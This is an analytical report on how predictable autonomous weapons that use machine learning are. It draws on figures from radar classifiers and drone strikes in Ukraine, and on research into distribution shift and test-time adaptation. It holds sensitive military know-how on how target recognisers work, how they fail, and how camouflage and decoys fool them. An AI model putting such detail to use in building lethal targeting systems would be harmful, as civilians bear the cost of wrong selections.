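# Predictability and battlefield performance in autonomous weapons that use machine learning

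## What learning-enabled weapons are and what predictability means

Autonomous weapons select and strike targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. The simplest, such as land mines, are old. In some newer designs, the software that recognises targets has learned its task from examples, such as labelled images or radar returns, and engineers could let it keep learning after launch. Learning lets a weapon pick out objects that no one could describe in a written rule. Learning also makes it harder for the people who launch the weapon to foresee what it will hit.

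Militaries want autonomy mainly for speed. Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, trace the argument to a model of combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Whoever completes the cycle faster has the advantage, so once one side automates a step, the other has to do the same. People also react too slowly to defend against incoming missiles. An autonomous weapon keeps working when jamming cuts its radio link, or in places where it can't maintain one, such as underwater. Some advocates add that software with a lower error rate than a soldier's would harm fewer civilians, but this argument depends on how accurate the software actually is.

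Governments have debated limits on these weapons for about a decade, particularly in the Group of Governmental Experts, which met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Possible constraints include freezing the software before launch, withholding fire when the software's confidence is low, limiting the area and duration of an attack, requiring a person to confirm each target, and retesting after every change. Which of these constraints make a learning-enabled weapon more predictable, and how much does each one reduce accuracy or speed?

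### From sensor reading to strike

The definition above follows *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) first published in October 2025. Once activated, the weapon uses force when its sensor readings match a target profile. This is a general description, such as the shape of a type of military vehicle, its heat pattern, its radar signature, or its speed and direction. The user supplies this description rather than a specific target, so the user does not know in advance which object the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where.

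A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then crashes into it. In an invented example, the operator sets the mission parameters before launch: armoured vehicles only, inside a square five kilometres on a side, for thirty minutes. After the drone reaches the square, its software finds a patch in one camera frame that might be a vehicle. The target recogniser, the part of the software that decides whether sensor data match the target profile, turns the patch's pixels into a score between 0 and 1, in this case 0.93. The developers have set the engagement threshold, the score above which the weapon may fire, at 0.90. Because the score is above the threshold, the software checks the drone's position and the time against the mission parameters, and the drone dives without anyone having looked at the vehicle. If the score had been 0.88, the drone would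 have flown on.

The drone can make two kinds of error. A false engagement is a strike on something that is not a lawful or intended target, such as a farm tractor. A missed target is a real armoured vehicle that the drone flies past.

Plenty of weapons with sophisticated software fall outside the definition. When a person picks the target and the software merely keeps the drone locked on to it, the ICRC does not count the weapon as autonomous on that account, and it also leaves out programs that advise people on targets. A case in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) brings out what is at stake in drawing the line there. A recognition program flags an unarmed individual as a threat. If a human has to decide what happens next, that person reviews the video, sees no weapon, and can leave it at that. Inside an autonomous weapon the same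 mistaken flag can lead straight to a strike. (It follows that a rule requiring human confirmation of every target takes a weapon out of the category for as long as people obey the rule.)

Autonomy and learning are separate properties, though people often confuse them. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a digest of studies by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes autonomy as a system's freedom in how it achieves its goals and warns against confusing it with intelligence. The ICRC lists mines, certain loitering munitions and the close-in systems that shoot down approaching missiles among the weapons already in use that select and strike targets autonomously, at least in some modes. Such weapons may use AI but do not have to.

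### Written rules, frozen models and learning after activation

The oldest kind of recogniser is a rule written by an engineer, such as to explode if the weight on the plate exceeds a set value, or to steer towards any radar emission of a certain type. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from the late 1980s, seeks out radars. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) uses it as an example of an early autonomous weapon whose simple tracking functions made it behave predictably. A written rule can still pick the wrong object, such as a civilian radar with a similar signal, but an engineer can read the rule and work out beforehand that it will.

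Programmers cannot write rules for recognising, for example, a tank seen from any angle and half hidden behind a hedge, because nobody knows how to specify what all such images have in common. Kwik and Van Engers argue that as militaries give software more complex jobs, such as classifying and prioritising targets, they will need models that learn from data, and that these models tend to be opaque.

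The usual choice is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. The network computes a score *s* = *f*(*x*, *w*), where *x* is the sensor data and *w* is the full set of weights. Training is the search for a good *w*. Engineers feed the network images whose correct labels they know. For each image, a program measures how far the score is from the label, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It usually goes through the whole collection many times. At the end, the network scores most of its training images correctly and, if the training went well, also new images that resemble them. Nobody chose the individual weights, and engineers can learn little from reading them about what in an image drives the score.

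A frozen model is a trained recogniser whose internal values, *w* in the formula, do not change during use. The weapon therefore uses the same network that the testers examined, and identical sensor data give an identical score. This makes the weapon more predictable, though less so than it sounds, because two battlefield images are practically never identical. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) warns that small changes in the input may produce chaotic changes in a network's output, and that testers cannot work through every condition. A frozen model can also become less accurate when the conditions around it change, for example when snow falls or the enemy repaints its vehicles.

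A weapon learns after activation if, once a person has activated it, it uses what it senses to change its own recogniser or decision rules. *w* then depends on what the weapon has sensed since launch. Two drones that were identical when they left the factory may later give the same truck different scores, and nobody can have tested the later versions because they did not exist at the time of the test. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) says that self-adaptive systems may alter their operating parameters beyond what their operators can monitor or control. The ICRC singles out this kind of weapon as potentially unlawful.

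Two common practices can be mistaken for learning after activation. When engineers retrain a network between missions and load the result, they replace one frozen model with another. A drone that keeps updating its estimate of a moving truck's position changes a stored position but not the network's weights.

There is little public information about which kind of recogniser weapons newer than the Harpy carry. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list 26 military systems with publicly documented uncrewed or AI functions. Three of these, the Russian Lancet and Geran-2 and the Turkish Kargu, are loitering munitions marked as deployed. They cite reports that the Lancet uses AI to select targets on its own. Their table records each system's developer, use and status, but not whether it learns after activation. A frozen model seems more likely for a munition that destroys itself on impact, since anything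 it learned in flight would be lost unless it first sent the changes to other drones.

### What predictability means

The standard reference on the subject is the UNIDIR study *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020). It starts from the demands that military AI do what people expect of it and do so for intelligible reasons. Predictability concerns the first demand and understandability the second.

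In *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues*, a glossary with Canadian defence funding, Doyle, Tucci and colleagues (2022) draw on Holland Michel's study to reduce predictability to the question "what will the system do?" They distinguish it from reliability, the extent to which a system fails, because a failure can be predictable. In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) ask nearly the same question and apply it to both correct and incorrect outcomes. A weapon can therefore be predictable and still fail often. For example, a mine that no longer explodes after years in wet ground is predictable to someone who knows its condition.

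A weapon's predictability is how well the people responsible can foresee what it will do, and with what effects, in given circumstances. It depends on both the system and the particular operation. Doyle and colleagues list system factors that include the data its developers trained it on, the variety of inputs they tested, and whether it goes on learning. Spazian and colleagues, citing the 2020 study, write that predictability is neither static nor universally measurable, and that it depends on outside factors, including the users' capacity to understand the system and the character of the environment.

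A land mine's mechanism is very predictable, but whoever lays one beside a road cannot say who will step on it. That is much easier to predict if the same mine is laid in a fenced and guarded strip. According to Kwik and Van Engers, an environment makes prediction harder when sensors reveal only part of it, the same action does not always have the same result, other people and machines are active in it, and it changes while the software is still computing. A battle in a city has all of these features.

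This also means that a weapon has no single predictability score. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate measurable outcomes such as performance and safety. That definition suggests a test in which operators write down what they expect the weapon to do in a given exercise, and their predictions are then compared with what it does. The result would hold only for those operators and that kind of exercise.

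A system is understandable if people can tell why it produces the outputs it does. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) quotes Holland Michel's study, which describes a black box as a system for which "we know the inputs and outputs but can't see the ..." in between. In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, Marijan (2025) classes deep neural networks as black boxes and is sceptical of the technical remedies. One remedy is to fit a simpler model, such as a short decision tree, to the network's outputs and read that instead. Because the tree only approximates the network, it may give a plausible but wrong reason for the network's output.

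Understandability usually helps with prediction, but either can exist without the other. People understand how a roadside mine works but can't predict whom it will kill. Testers might run an opaque recogniser so many times on imagery of one stretch of sea that they can predict its behaviour there very well without knowing why it behaves that way.

Accuracy is the share of all classifications that are correct. Because it is an average, it does not show whether individual errors can be predicted. Suppose a recogniser classifies 98 of every 100 vehicles correctly, and the two it gets wrong look to a human much like the rest. Its error rate over a long campaign is easy to forecast, but nobody can tell whether it will misclassify the vehicle now in front of the camera. Now suppose a cruder recogniser gets only 70 in 100 right, but fails only on vehicles under camouflage netting, which it always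 rejects. A commander who knows where the netting is can predict what this recogniser will do in each case. UNIDIR (2021) uses the term "known unknowns" for failures like the first recogniser's, which people can be sure will occur but cannot anticipate.

### Measuring performance

Accuracy has a further weakness when targets are rare, as Doyle and colleagues point out for unbalanced data in general. If 10 vehicles out of 1,000 in an area are military, a program that rejects every vehicle it meets is 99 per cent accurate and militarily worthless. It is more useful to keep the two kinds of error apart and to add a measure of speed:

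- Share of real targets recognised: the real targets that the recogniser accepts, divided by all the real targets that it scores. Statisticians call this recall.
- Share of non-targets wrongly accepted: the non-targets that the recogniser accepts, divided by all the non-targets that it scores. This is the false positive rate.
- Time from detection to strike: the interval between the moment the sensors first pick up an object and the moment the weapon hits it.

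The proportion of strikes that go wrong depends on what else is in the area, so neither share measures it. Suppose a recogniser accepts 90 per cent of real targets and 2 per cent of everything else, and the weapon strikes whatever it accepts. Among the 1,000 vehicles above, it would strike 9 of the 10 military ones and about 20 of the 990 others, so more than two thirds of the strikes would be false engagements. If the same weapon, with the same software and threshold, were used where 500 of 1,000 vehicles are military, it would strike 450 military vehicles and 10 others, and roughly 2 per cent of the strikes would be false engagements.

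Raising the engagement threshold lowers both shares, so there are fewer false engagements but more missed targets. A weapon that waits for a few more camera frames, or for a person to look at the picture, can act on better information, but by then a vehicle may have driven out of view or an incoming missile may have struck.

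## What learned target recognition gains and where it loses accuracy

The Swedish company Saab makes a radar that tracks incoming shells and rockets and estimates where they were fired from and will land. The estimates improve if the software knows the type of projectile, since a mortar bomb and a rocket fly differently. Saab's engineers wrote rules to identify the type. A simplified early version checks the projectile's launch angle, then its launch speed, and for the fastest projectiles, how strongly they reflect radar waves, to distinguish rockets from smaller gun shells.

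Tennebø (2022), in *Improving classification of ballistic, non-cooperative radar targets*, compared Saab's rules for classifying projectiles with several learning methods on 2,259 radar tracks from live firings. Saab's second-generation rules, which use six classes (light and heavy mortars, guns and rockets), were 85.2 per cent accurate, while the best learned model was 98.4 per cent accurate. An older set of Saab rules was 90.2 per cent accurate but used only three classes. Much of the gain from learning came from classes that the rules handled badly. The second-generation rules recognised only 57 per cent of light mortar rounds and none of the 16 heavy rockets, nearly all of which they labelled as light rockets. With only the first second of radar data, a learned model was already 96.4 per cent accurate.

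The winning method was a large set of decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no checks much like the ones Saab's engineers had written, but a program chose the checks and cut-off values from examples. Tennebø printed a tree from a closely related method, and its first checks nearly match Saab's early rule. Further down, it has finer cut-offs for steeply fired rounds and uses acceleration, which the engineers had left out. An engineer can read one such tree, but the winning model has a hundred for each of the six classes. A neural network trained on the same tracks did less well, at 91.1 per cent, though still better than the six-class rules.

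This gain is in classifying shells rather than choosing targets, and it holds for familiar shells. All the heavy rocket tracks came from one series of rounds and the light gun tracks from two, so Tennebø, a Saab employee, could only test the software on rounds from the same firings that supplied its training examples. The results don't show how well it would classify a new type of rocket.

High accuracy can also hide weaker performance on the objects that matter. *LSTM-based Classifier for Counter-Battery Radars*, by junhwank, describes a neural network, covered by a South Korean army patent, that separates shells from birds, aircraft and false detections. Its accuracy on real radar data was 94.3 per cent, but its F1 score, which combines the share of real shells it catches with the share of its alarms that are genuine, was only 0.85.

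People can seldom write usable rules for recognising targets in camera images, so the gain from learning is that the weapon can do the task at all. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a targeting module from the Ukrainian company ZIR System. Its software learned from publicly available images to distinguish infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks, among others, and it locks on from a kilometre away. The report gives the module's range, its precision (about 90 centimetres) and the speed of vehicles it can hit, but not how often it mistakes a civilian van for a military truck.

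### Strike success in Ukraine

The best-known combat figures concern terminal guidance, in which software steers a drone over the last stretch to its target. Pilots fly small attack drones by live video from a camera in the nose. The radio link often fails just before impact because a hill or building blocks it or a jammer protects the target. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target while the picture is still good. In a module from the company The Fourth Law, the pilot flips a switch and a red square appears around an object such as a truck. One algorithm then follows the truck from frame to frame while another flies the drone. The software only has to find the same object in each new frame, without identifying it as a truck or determining whose it is.

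According to CSIS, terminal guidance raises the share of successful strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on these numbers, but the numbers did not come from a controlled trial, and some of the companies sell the product. A person had confirmed the target in each case. The definition of success is fairly loose, since the drone has to land within a reasonable radius of the target but need not hit a tank's weak point.

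The size of the improvement depends heavily on the success rate without guidance, and estimates of that rate vary. The same CSIS report puts it at 30 to 50 per cent for highly skilled pilots. *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* (Nover) gives the same range, citing an unnamed Ukrainian official who spoke to Reuters in 2024. The official's figure of 80 per cent for AI-guided drones was a prediction. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) draws on records Jajcay kept during six months as a volunteer on a drone team in 2024 and 2025. The team's hand-flown drones hit the intended target and exploded in 43 per cent of sorties, or 20 to 30 per cent if missions the team had to decline are included.

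Jajcay's records allow a rough check on the CSIS figures. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31 per cent of the team's sorties. If terminal guidance had saved all of those drones and they had all hit their targets, the team's success rate would have been 74 per cent. A rate of 70 to 80 per cent is therefore believable for a competent team, though probably near the top of what guidance alone could deliver. But a rate in that range would have been less than double the team's actual rate, well short of the three- to fourfold gain that CSIS reports. Guidance also would not have helped in the roughly one sortie in ten in which the drone arrived but its warhead failed to explode.

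Few drones had such guidance at first. In 2024, Ukraine built nearly two million drones and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones. As late as June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) found that neither side was using AI drones at scale. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates the start of large-scale AI targeting to 2025 for short-range drones and to 2026 for the fixed-wing drones used to hunt supply trucks far behind the front.

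The Hornet, a cheap American-made loitering munition, is the most prominent of the fixed-wing drones. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets over three months, and that AI guidance and targeting featured in most of the strikes. Okunev (2026) spent several days with a Hornet crew for *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front*. A deputy commander of the crew's detachment said that the unit now makes as many successful strikes in a day as it once did in a week, and partly credited better tactics, more experienced crews and closer work with intelligence units. The Hornet is also plentiful, and a unit that launches more drones will score more hits even if each drone is no more accurate than before. Okunev does not give the number of launches, which is needed to calculate a hit rate.

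Guidance has also left drones exposed to countermeasures other than jamming. In The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of Ukraine's Azov corps estimated that jamming makes up about a tenth of the effort to counter drones. The rest includes nets, interceptor drones and people with shotguns. Militarnyi's *American Hornet* mentions reports of misses in which the automatic lock-on failed to account for small obstacles.

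Whether the Hornet chooses its own target depends on how the crew uses it. The Azov officer said that the software can recognise a type of target and attack it without an operator, but that unit policy leaves the decision to the operator. In the procedure Okunev describes, the operator confirms the target and places a cursor over the vehicle before the software takes over. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says in France 24's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* that the drone can select its target independently. The Hornet is therefore an autonomous weapon only when the software chooses the target. Neither the Azov officer nor Okunev gives a separate hit rate for this mode or a count of wrong choices.

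Less information is available on Russian drones. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reports that the developers of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that went into serial production in May 2025, describe it as striking autonomously after an operator has chosen the target, which would again be terminal guidance. The combat figures are therefore decent evidence that software can follow a target a person has chosen, but very weak evidence that it can choose targets correctly.

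### Why a frozen model fails when conditions change

Picking targets depends on recognition, which is sensitive to distribution shift. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train a recogniser and the data it receives in use.

Training fits a network's scores to the training images but does not directly control its scores for images unlike them. Suppose nearly every training image of a tank shows it from the side. The network may learn to give high scores to the outline of a turret and gun, but perhaps also to a row of road wheels or the churned mud under the tanks. From directly above, the wheels are hidden and the gun is a thin line. A model whose weights are frozen computes its scores the same way as before, but they no longer separate tanks from other things very well.

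The score will not necessarily drop when an image is unlike anything in the training data, because training pushes scores towards 0 or 1 and an ordinary recogniser has no separate output for unfamiliar images. It can give an object a high score for reasons that no longer have anything to do with tanks.

An experimental US Air Force targeting program performed poorly in an early test when its sensor data changed, as Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported in December 2021. The program had performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its own confidence was 90 per cent. The 90 per cent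 was not a measured success rate, and Defense One does not give the program's accuracy before the change. The test changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles at once, so it can't show which change caused the poor performance.

The gap between the program's 25 per cent accuracy and its 90 per cent confidence is the more worrying result. If its confidence had also fallen, an engagement threshold would have stopped most of its mistakes, but mistakes made with 90 per cent confidence will often pass the threshold. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot whom Defense One cites, also attributes such failures in general to training data with too many examples from one vantage point and too few from others. Makers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians, but pictures of another country's missiles from every angle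 are much harder to get.

In a small example from Saab's radar data, Tennebø's learned model was less accurate and less consistent on the type of target with fewer examples. The data included 836 heavy mortar tracks and 16 heavy rockets. Working from summary values for each track, the model classified about 98 per cent of the heavy mortar rounds correctly, and this barely changed when Tennebø divided the data differently into training and test sets. Accuracy on the heavy rockets averaged 82 per cent and varied widely between divisions, with a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. These rockets all came from the same series of rounds, so an unfamiliar one would probably be even harder to classify.

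Fog, rain, snow and darkness also reduce accuracy by removing detail from optical and infrared images, and the main result is likely to be missed targets. CSIS reports that Ukrainian drones recognise targets from up to two kilometres away in optimal conditions but from an average of one kilometre in combat. The report does not separate the effect of weather from the other difficulties of combat.

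Camouflage hides the features the recogniser has learned to use, so it too mostly causes missed targets. Decoys tend to cause false identifications. An inflatable tank has the outline of a real one, and if the target profile is essentially that outline, the recogniser can work as designed and still send the weapon to the wrong object. New vehicle types can cause either error. The recogniser may miss a new armoured vehicle that matches nothing in the training data, or classify unfamiliar farm machinery as a rocket launcher.

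Sources disagree about how well current recognition systems cope with deception, and most of those who comment have an interest in the answer. CSIS credits AI-enabled recognition with countering decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, yet lists both among the main obstacles to it. It also says the models need continual updates with real-world data to stay accurate. Even Matviyuk, a Ukrainian weapon maker quoted by Air Force Times, restricts his recommendation of autonomous targeting to "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged".

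In 2026 Russian units began painting zebra stripes on supply trucks, apparently to confuse the Hornet's software. The crew that Okunev visited said, in effect, that the Russians were welcome to continue. The stripes may not work, or the crew may want the Russians to keep spending effort on them. The crew's strike totals don't show whether the stripes confuse the software, because an operator who confirms each target can recognise a striped truck even if the software doesn't.

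Sound sensors have the same weakness as cameras. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that detects drones and missiles, uses a learned model to classify sounds, and CSIS gives its false positive rate as 1.6 per cent. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train the model on it. Until then, the 1.6 per cent figure applies only to older drones.

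### Rare targets and small error rates

A change in conditions can make a weapon that selects its own targets less accurate. In a hypothetical example, a loitering munition's recogniser scores every object in an area containing 20 military vehicles and 2,000 other objects, such as cars, tractors, sheds and wrecks. In the conditions it was trained for, it recognises 90 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the other objects, so it selects 18 military vehicles and 20 other objects. After it snows and the enemy puts up netting, the same model, without any updates, recognises 60 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly accepts 3 per cent of the other objects, so it selects 12 military vehicles and 60 other objects.

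The table also shows what would happen if only one of the two rates had changed.

| Conditions | Real targets recognised | Other objects accepted | Military vehicles selected | Other objects selected | Share of selections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 90% | 1% | 18 | 20 | 53% |
| Only recognition falls | 60% | 1% | 12 | 20 | 63% |
| Only false acceptance rises | 90% | 3% | 18 | 60 | 77% |
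| Both change | 60% | 3% | 12 | 60 | 83% |

The rise in false acceptance from 1 to 3 per cent does more harm than the larger fall in recognition from 90 to 60 per cent. If *T* is the number of real targets, *N* the number of other objects, *r* the share of targets recognised and *a* the share of other objects accepted, then the wrong share of selections is *aN* / (*rT* + *aN*). Here *N* is a hundred times *T*, so each additional percentage point of false acceptance adds 20 wrong selections, as many as there are military vehicles in the area. To keep wrong selections to one in ten while recognising 90 per cent of the targets, the recogniser could accept only 2 of the 2,000 other objects, a rate of 0.1 per cent.

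Overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance when targets are rare. After the snow, it falls only from 98.9 to 96.6 per cent, even though the number of objects wrongly selected triples.

The errors are also likely to follow a pattern. If a snow-covered tractor of a certain make scores above the threshold, most tractors of that make probably will too, and every drone carrying the same frozen model will repeat the mistake. Sending more drones into the area would then produce more strikes on tractors.

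This is why militaries want recognisers that adapt. The Azov officer said that on the Ukrainian front everything can be different within three months, from navigation to control systems. Engineers can collect new images and retrain the model, but a weapon that encounters snow before they finish has to use the old one. If it could adjust to the snow and return to its original rates, it would find 6 more military vehicles in the invented area and wrongly select 40 fewer other objects. People worried about civilians would also have reason to want that reduction in wrong selections, provided that the weapon adjusts in the right direction. It would have to do so with nobody in the search area to identify which snow-covered shapes are tanks.

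## Learning after activation and why it is hard to foresee

Machine-learning researchers call this problem test-time adaptation. The software has to adjust a trained model to new conditions using only the incoming data, without correct labels. Nearly all the evidence on how well this works comes from tests on ordinary photographs.

There appears to be no public evidence that any fielded weapon learns after activation. A policy paper from GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, states that programmers cannot predict how learning algorithms will evolve once deployed, but this is a general point about responsibility and doesn't show that such a weapon is in service. As far as is known, Ukrainian teams such as Zvook's update their systems by retraining them between uses. Little is public about the recognisers in weapons, so the absence of public evidence only weakly suggests that no such weapon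 exists.

### How a model can change during use

Most of the experiments use one of two collections of artificially damaged images. CIFAR-10-C has small images in ten categories, such as frogs and trucks, and ImageNet-C has larger ones in 1,000 categories. Both contain 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and snow, at five levels of severity. The researchers withhold the correct labels from the model and use them to measure whether it improves.

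The mildest method changes only the network's normalisation. Many networks contain layers that rescale the numbers passing through them:

*x̄* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *μ* is the average of a number across the training images and *σ* is its spread. Fog lowers the contrast of every image, which shifts these numbers, so later layers receive values unlike those in training. Recalculating *μ* and *σ* from the latest batch of images, without changing the weights, corrects for this. In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) found that this raised a standard network's accuracy on the most heavily damaged ImageNet-C images from 18.2 to 31.7 per cent. The computing time for a batch of 64 images rose only from 38.7 to 41.1 milliseconds.

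Even this small change removes one assurance of a frozen model, that the same picture gets the same score. Because *μ* and *σ* now come from the whole batch, a truck's score depends partly on what else the camera has just recorded. The same picture of a truck could score differently in a batch of tanks than in a batch of houses.

Entropy minimisation also changes some of the weights. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

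*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>c</sub> log *p*<sub>c</sub>

Here *p*<sub>c</sub> is the probability the model gives to category *c*, and the sum runs over all categories. If a model gives a vehicle a 60 per cent chance of being military and 40 per cent of being civilian, *H* is about 0.67 (using natural logarithms). At 90 and 10 per cent, it is about 0.33. After each batch, the software shifts the weights slightly to lower the average entropy, which makes the model more confident in whatever it already predicted. The formula does not use the true label, so a confident wrong prediction has the same low entropy as an equally confident correct one.

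Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) reported the founding experiment in *Tent*. They had observed that low-entropy predictions are more often correct, and hoped that lowering entropy would reduce errors. Their method, also called Tent, recalculates the normalisation statistics and then trains only the scale and shift that follow each normalisation step, which make up less than 1 per cent of the network's parameters. On the most damaged CIFAR-10-C images, Tent reduced the error rate from 40.8 to 14.3 per cent, while recalculating the statistics alone reduced it to 17.3 per cent. In one difficult case, a model trained on handwritten digits had to read house numbers in street photographs, and Tent raised the error rate from 71.3 to 79.8 per cent, probably because most of the predictions it reinforced were wrong.

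A model can also train on its own predictions. The software treats the more confident ones as correct labels and runs ordinary training on them. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, this method had an error rate of 15.7 per cent on CIFAR-10-C, slightly worse than Tent's. It needs the same kind of weight calculation as Tent, so the computing time should be similar, or longer for versions that run two copies of the network.

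Variants that need less computation leave the network's weights unchanged. *Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment* (2025) describes a method that keeps running statistics for each category and updates them from images it classifies confidently. Another method, in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Latent Subspace Coefficients Search* (2025), adds 87 milliseconds to a 652-millisecond run of the network and discards its adjustment after every image. This gives up any benefit from earlier images but stops errors from carrying over.

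Unlike the other methods, reinforcement learning needs feedback on the model's answers. In *Test-Time Adaptation with Binary Feedback*, Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2025) had the software request feedback on whether its answers were correct for the few images where its confidence was lowest. Correct answers received a reward of +1 and incorrect ones −1, and the software adjusted the weights to make rewarded answers more probable. It also rewarded answers on other images, without requesting feedback, if they stayed the same when it switched off random parts of the network. Average accuracy was 13.3 percentage points higher than with competing methods. The software runs the network several times per image and trains repeatedly on stored examples, so it requires more computation than Tent.

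To learn after activation, a weapon would need feedback on whether it chose its targets correctly, and it is hard to see where that feedback would come from. A loitering munition is destroyed when it hits, so something else would have to observe the result and pass the assessment to other drones. Camera footage of an explosion confirms a hit, but not that the target was military. A weapon rewarded for explosions would learn to hit targets, but not necessarily to choose them correctly.

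### The cost in time

Sreeram and colleagues also tested the methods under time pressure. In their strictest test, a new batch of 64 images arrived every 39.9 milliseconds, whether or not the software had finished the previous one, and every skipped batch counted as wrong. The table gives results for the frozen network, normalisation, Tent and two later methods, ETA and CMF. ETA resembles Tent but learns only from selected images, and CMF blends the changing weights with the original ones.

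| Method | Time per batch | Accuracy with no time limit | Accuracy when batches keep arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 38.7 ms | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Normalisation only | 41.1 ms | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| Tent | 97.1 ms | 42.9% | 16.6% |
| ETA | 97.7 ms | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| CMF | 160.1 ms | 49.1% | 11.5% |

The method that was most accurate with no time limit was the least accurate in this table when time was limited. Tent answers a batch almost as fast as the frozen network does, but it then spends about 56 milliseconds adjusting its weights and misses the next batch while it does so. It processed only 41 per cent of the batches. When batches arrived at a quarter of the rate, the methods ranked nearly the same as with no time limit.

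These timings come from a desktop graphics card, and a small drone's computer would be slower. A drone that circles for half an hour may still have time to spare between images. A gun shooting down missiles has much less time, so normalisation may be the only one of these methods that is fast enough.

Stopping the learning early can be worse than never starting it. In another test, the researchers gave each method one extra second of computing time per kind of damage and then froze it. Five of the six methods that change weights fell to 0.1 per cent accuracy, the same as random guessing among 1,000 categories. The normalisation statistics had not settled by then. The sixth method had kept the original statistics and stayed at 32.2 per cent. A switch that turns learning off in flight would therefore need its own testing.

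### Why short tests can miss a collapse

Two 2026 studies of Tent seem to contradict each other. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested Tent on all 75 combinations of damage and severity in CIFAR-10-C, starting from a fresh copy of the model each time. Accuracy rose by 13.3 percentage points on average, and from 56.5 to 81.4 per cent at the highest severity. It fell in only six combinations, all of them mild damage on which the frozen model was already at least about 90 per cent accurate. The losses were small, such as 1.1 points on slightly brightened pictures. They then ran Tent through 256 batches without a reset and saw no collapse. When noisy images recurred, accuracy on them was 2 points higher than the first time.

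Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, used the same type of network with the same starting accuracy of 56.5 per cent. They ran it through the full sequence of damaged images twenty times without a reset, and Tent's accuracy averaged 20.1 per cent. Each round had 15 kinds of damage with 10,000 images each, so the whole run came to three million images, or about 47,000 batches. The two studies also used different batch sizes, but the length of the run most likely explains the opposite results, and an engineer who ended the test after 256 batches would have had no warning of the drop in accuracy.

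Whether adaptation helps also depends on how severe the conditions are. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) tested adaptation on long image streams in which one kind of damage gradually gives way to another. On the easy streams, ETA raised accuracy from 33.9 to 43.2 per cent. On the hard ones, the frozen model was only 1.3 per cent accurate, and ETA reduced that to 0.3. Its predictions had narrowed to a few categories, and eventually it assigned no images to any of the ten categories the researchers were tracking. If a recogniser with only two categories, military and civilian, collapsed in this way, it would label everything military or everything civilian.

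Learning can recover a great deal even in hard conditions if the software limits it. ROID, a method that repeatedly mixes the original weights back in, reached 12.5 per cent on the same hard streams. Lim and colleagues raised this to 22.2 per cent by resetting some of the network's layers whenever its predictions bunched into too few categories. A column of forty real tanks would also produce bunched predictions and could trigger an unneeded reset, but in their experiments unneeded resets did no harm and even helped. The resets give an operator more to foresee, because their timing depends on what the sensors pick up.

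Collapse is an extreme form of forgetting. The weights that respond to a snow-covered tank also affect the score of an ambulance, so adjusting them for the tank changes the ambulance's score too. If the drone sees only tanks for an hour, no ambulance appears in the data to counteract the change. To measure forgetting, Sójka and colleagues counted the images that the original model had classified correctly and the adapted one got wrong. In most of their experiments with standard methods, the share of such images grew as the run went on.

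Adapting to some categories can also improve a model's accuracy on others, instead of making it forget them. Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh (2025), in *BoTTA*, adapted a model on noisy images from only two of the ten CIFAR-10 categories. With SHOT, a method in which the model trains on its own guesses, accuracy on the other eight more than doubled. Noise affects images of frogs and trucks in much the same way, so what the model learns from one can carry over to the other.

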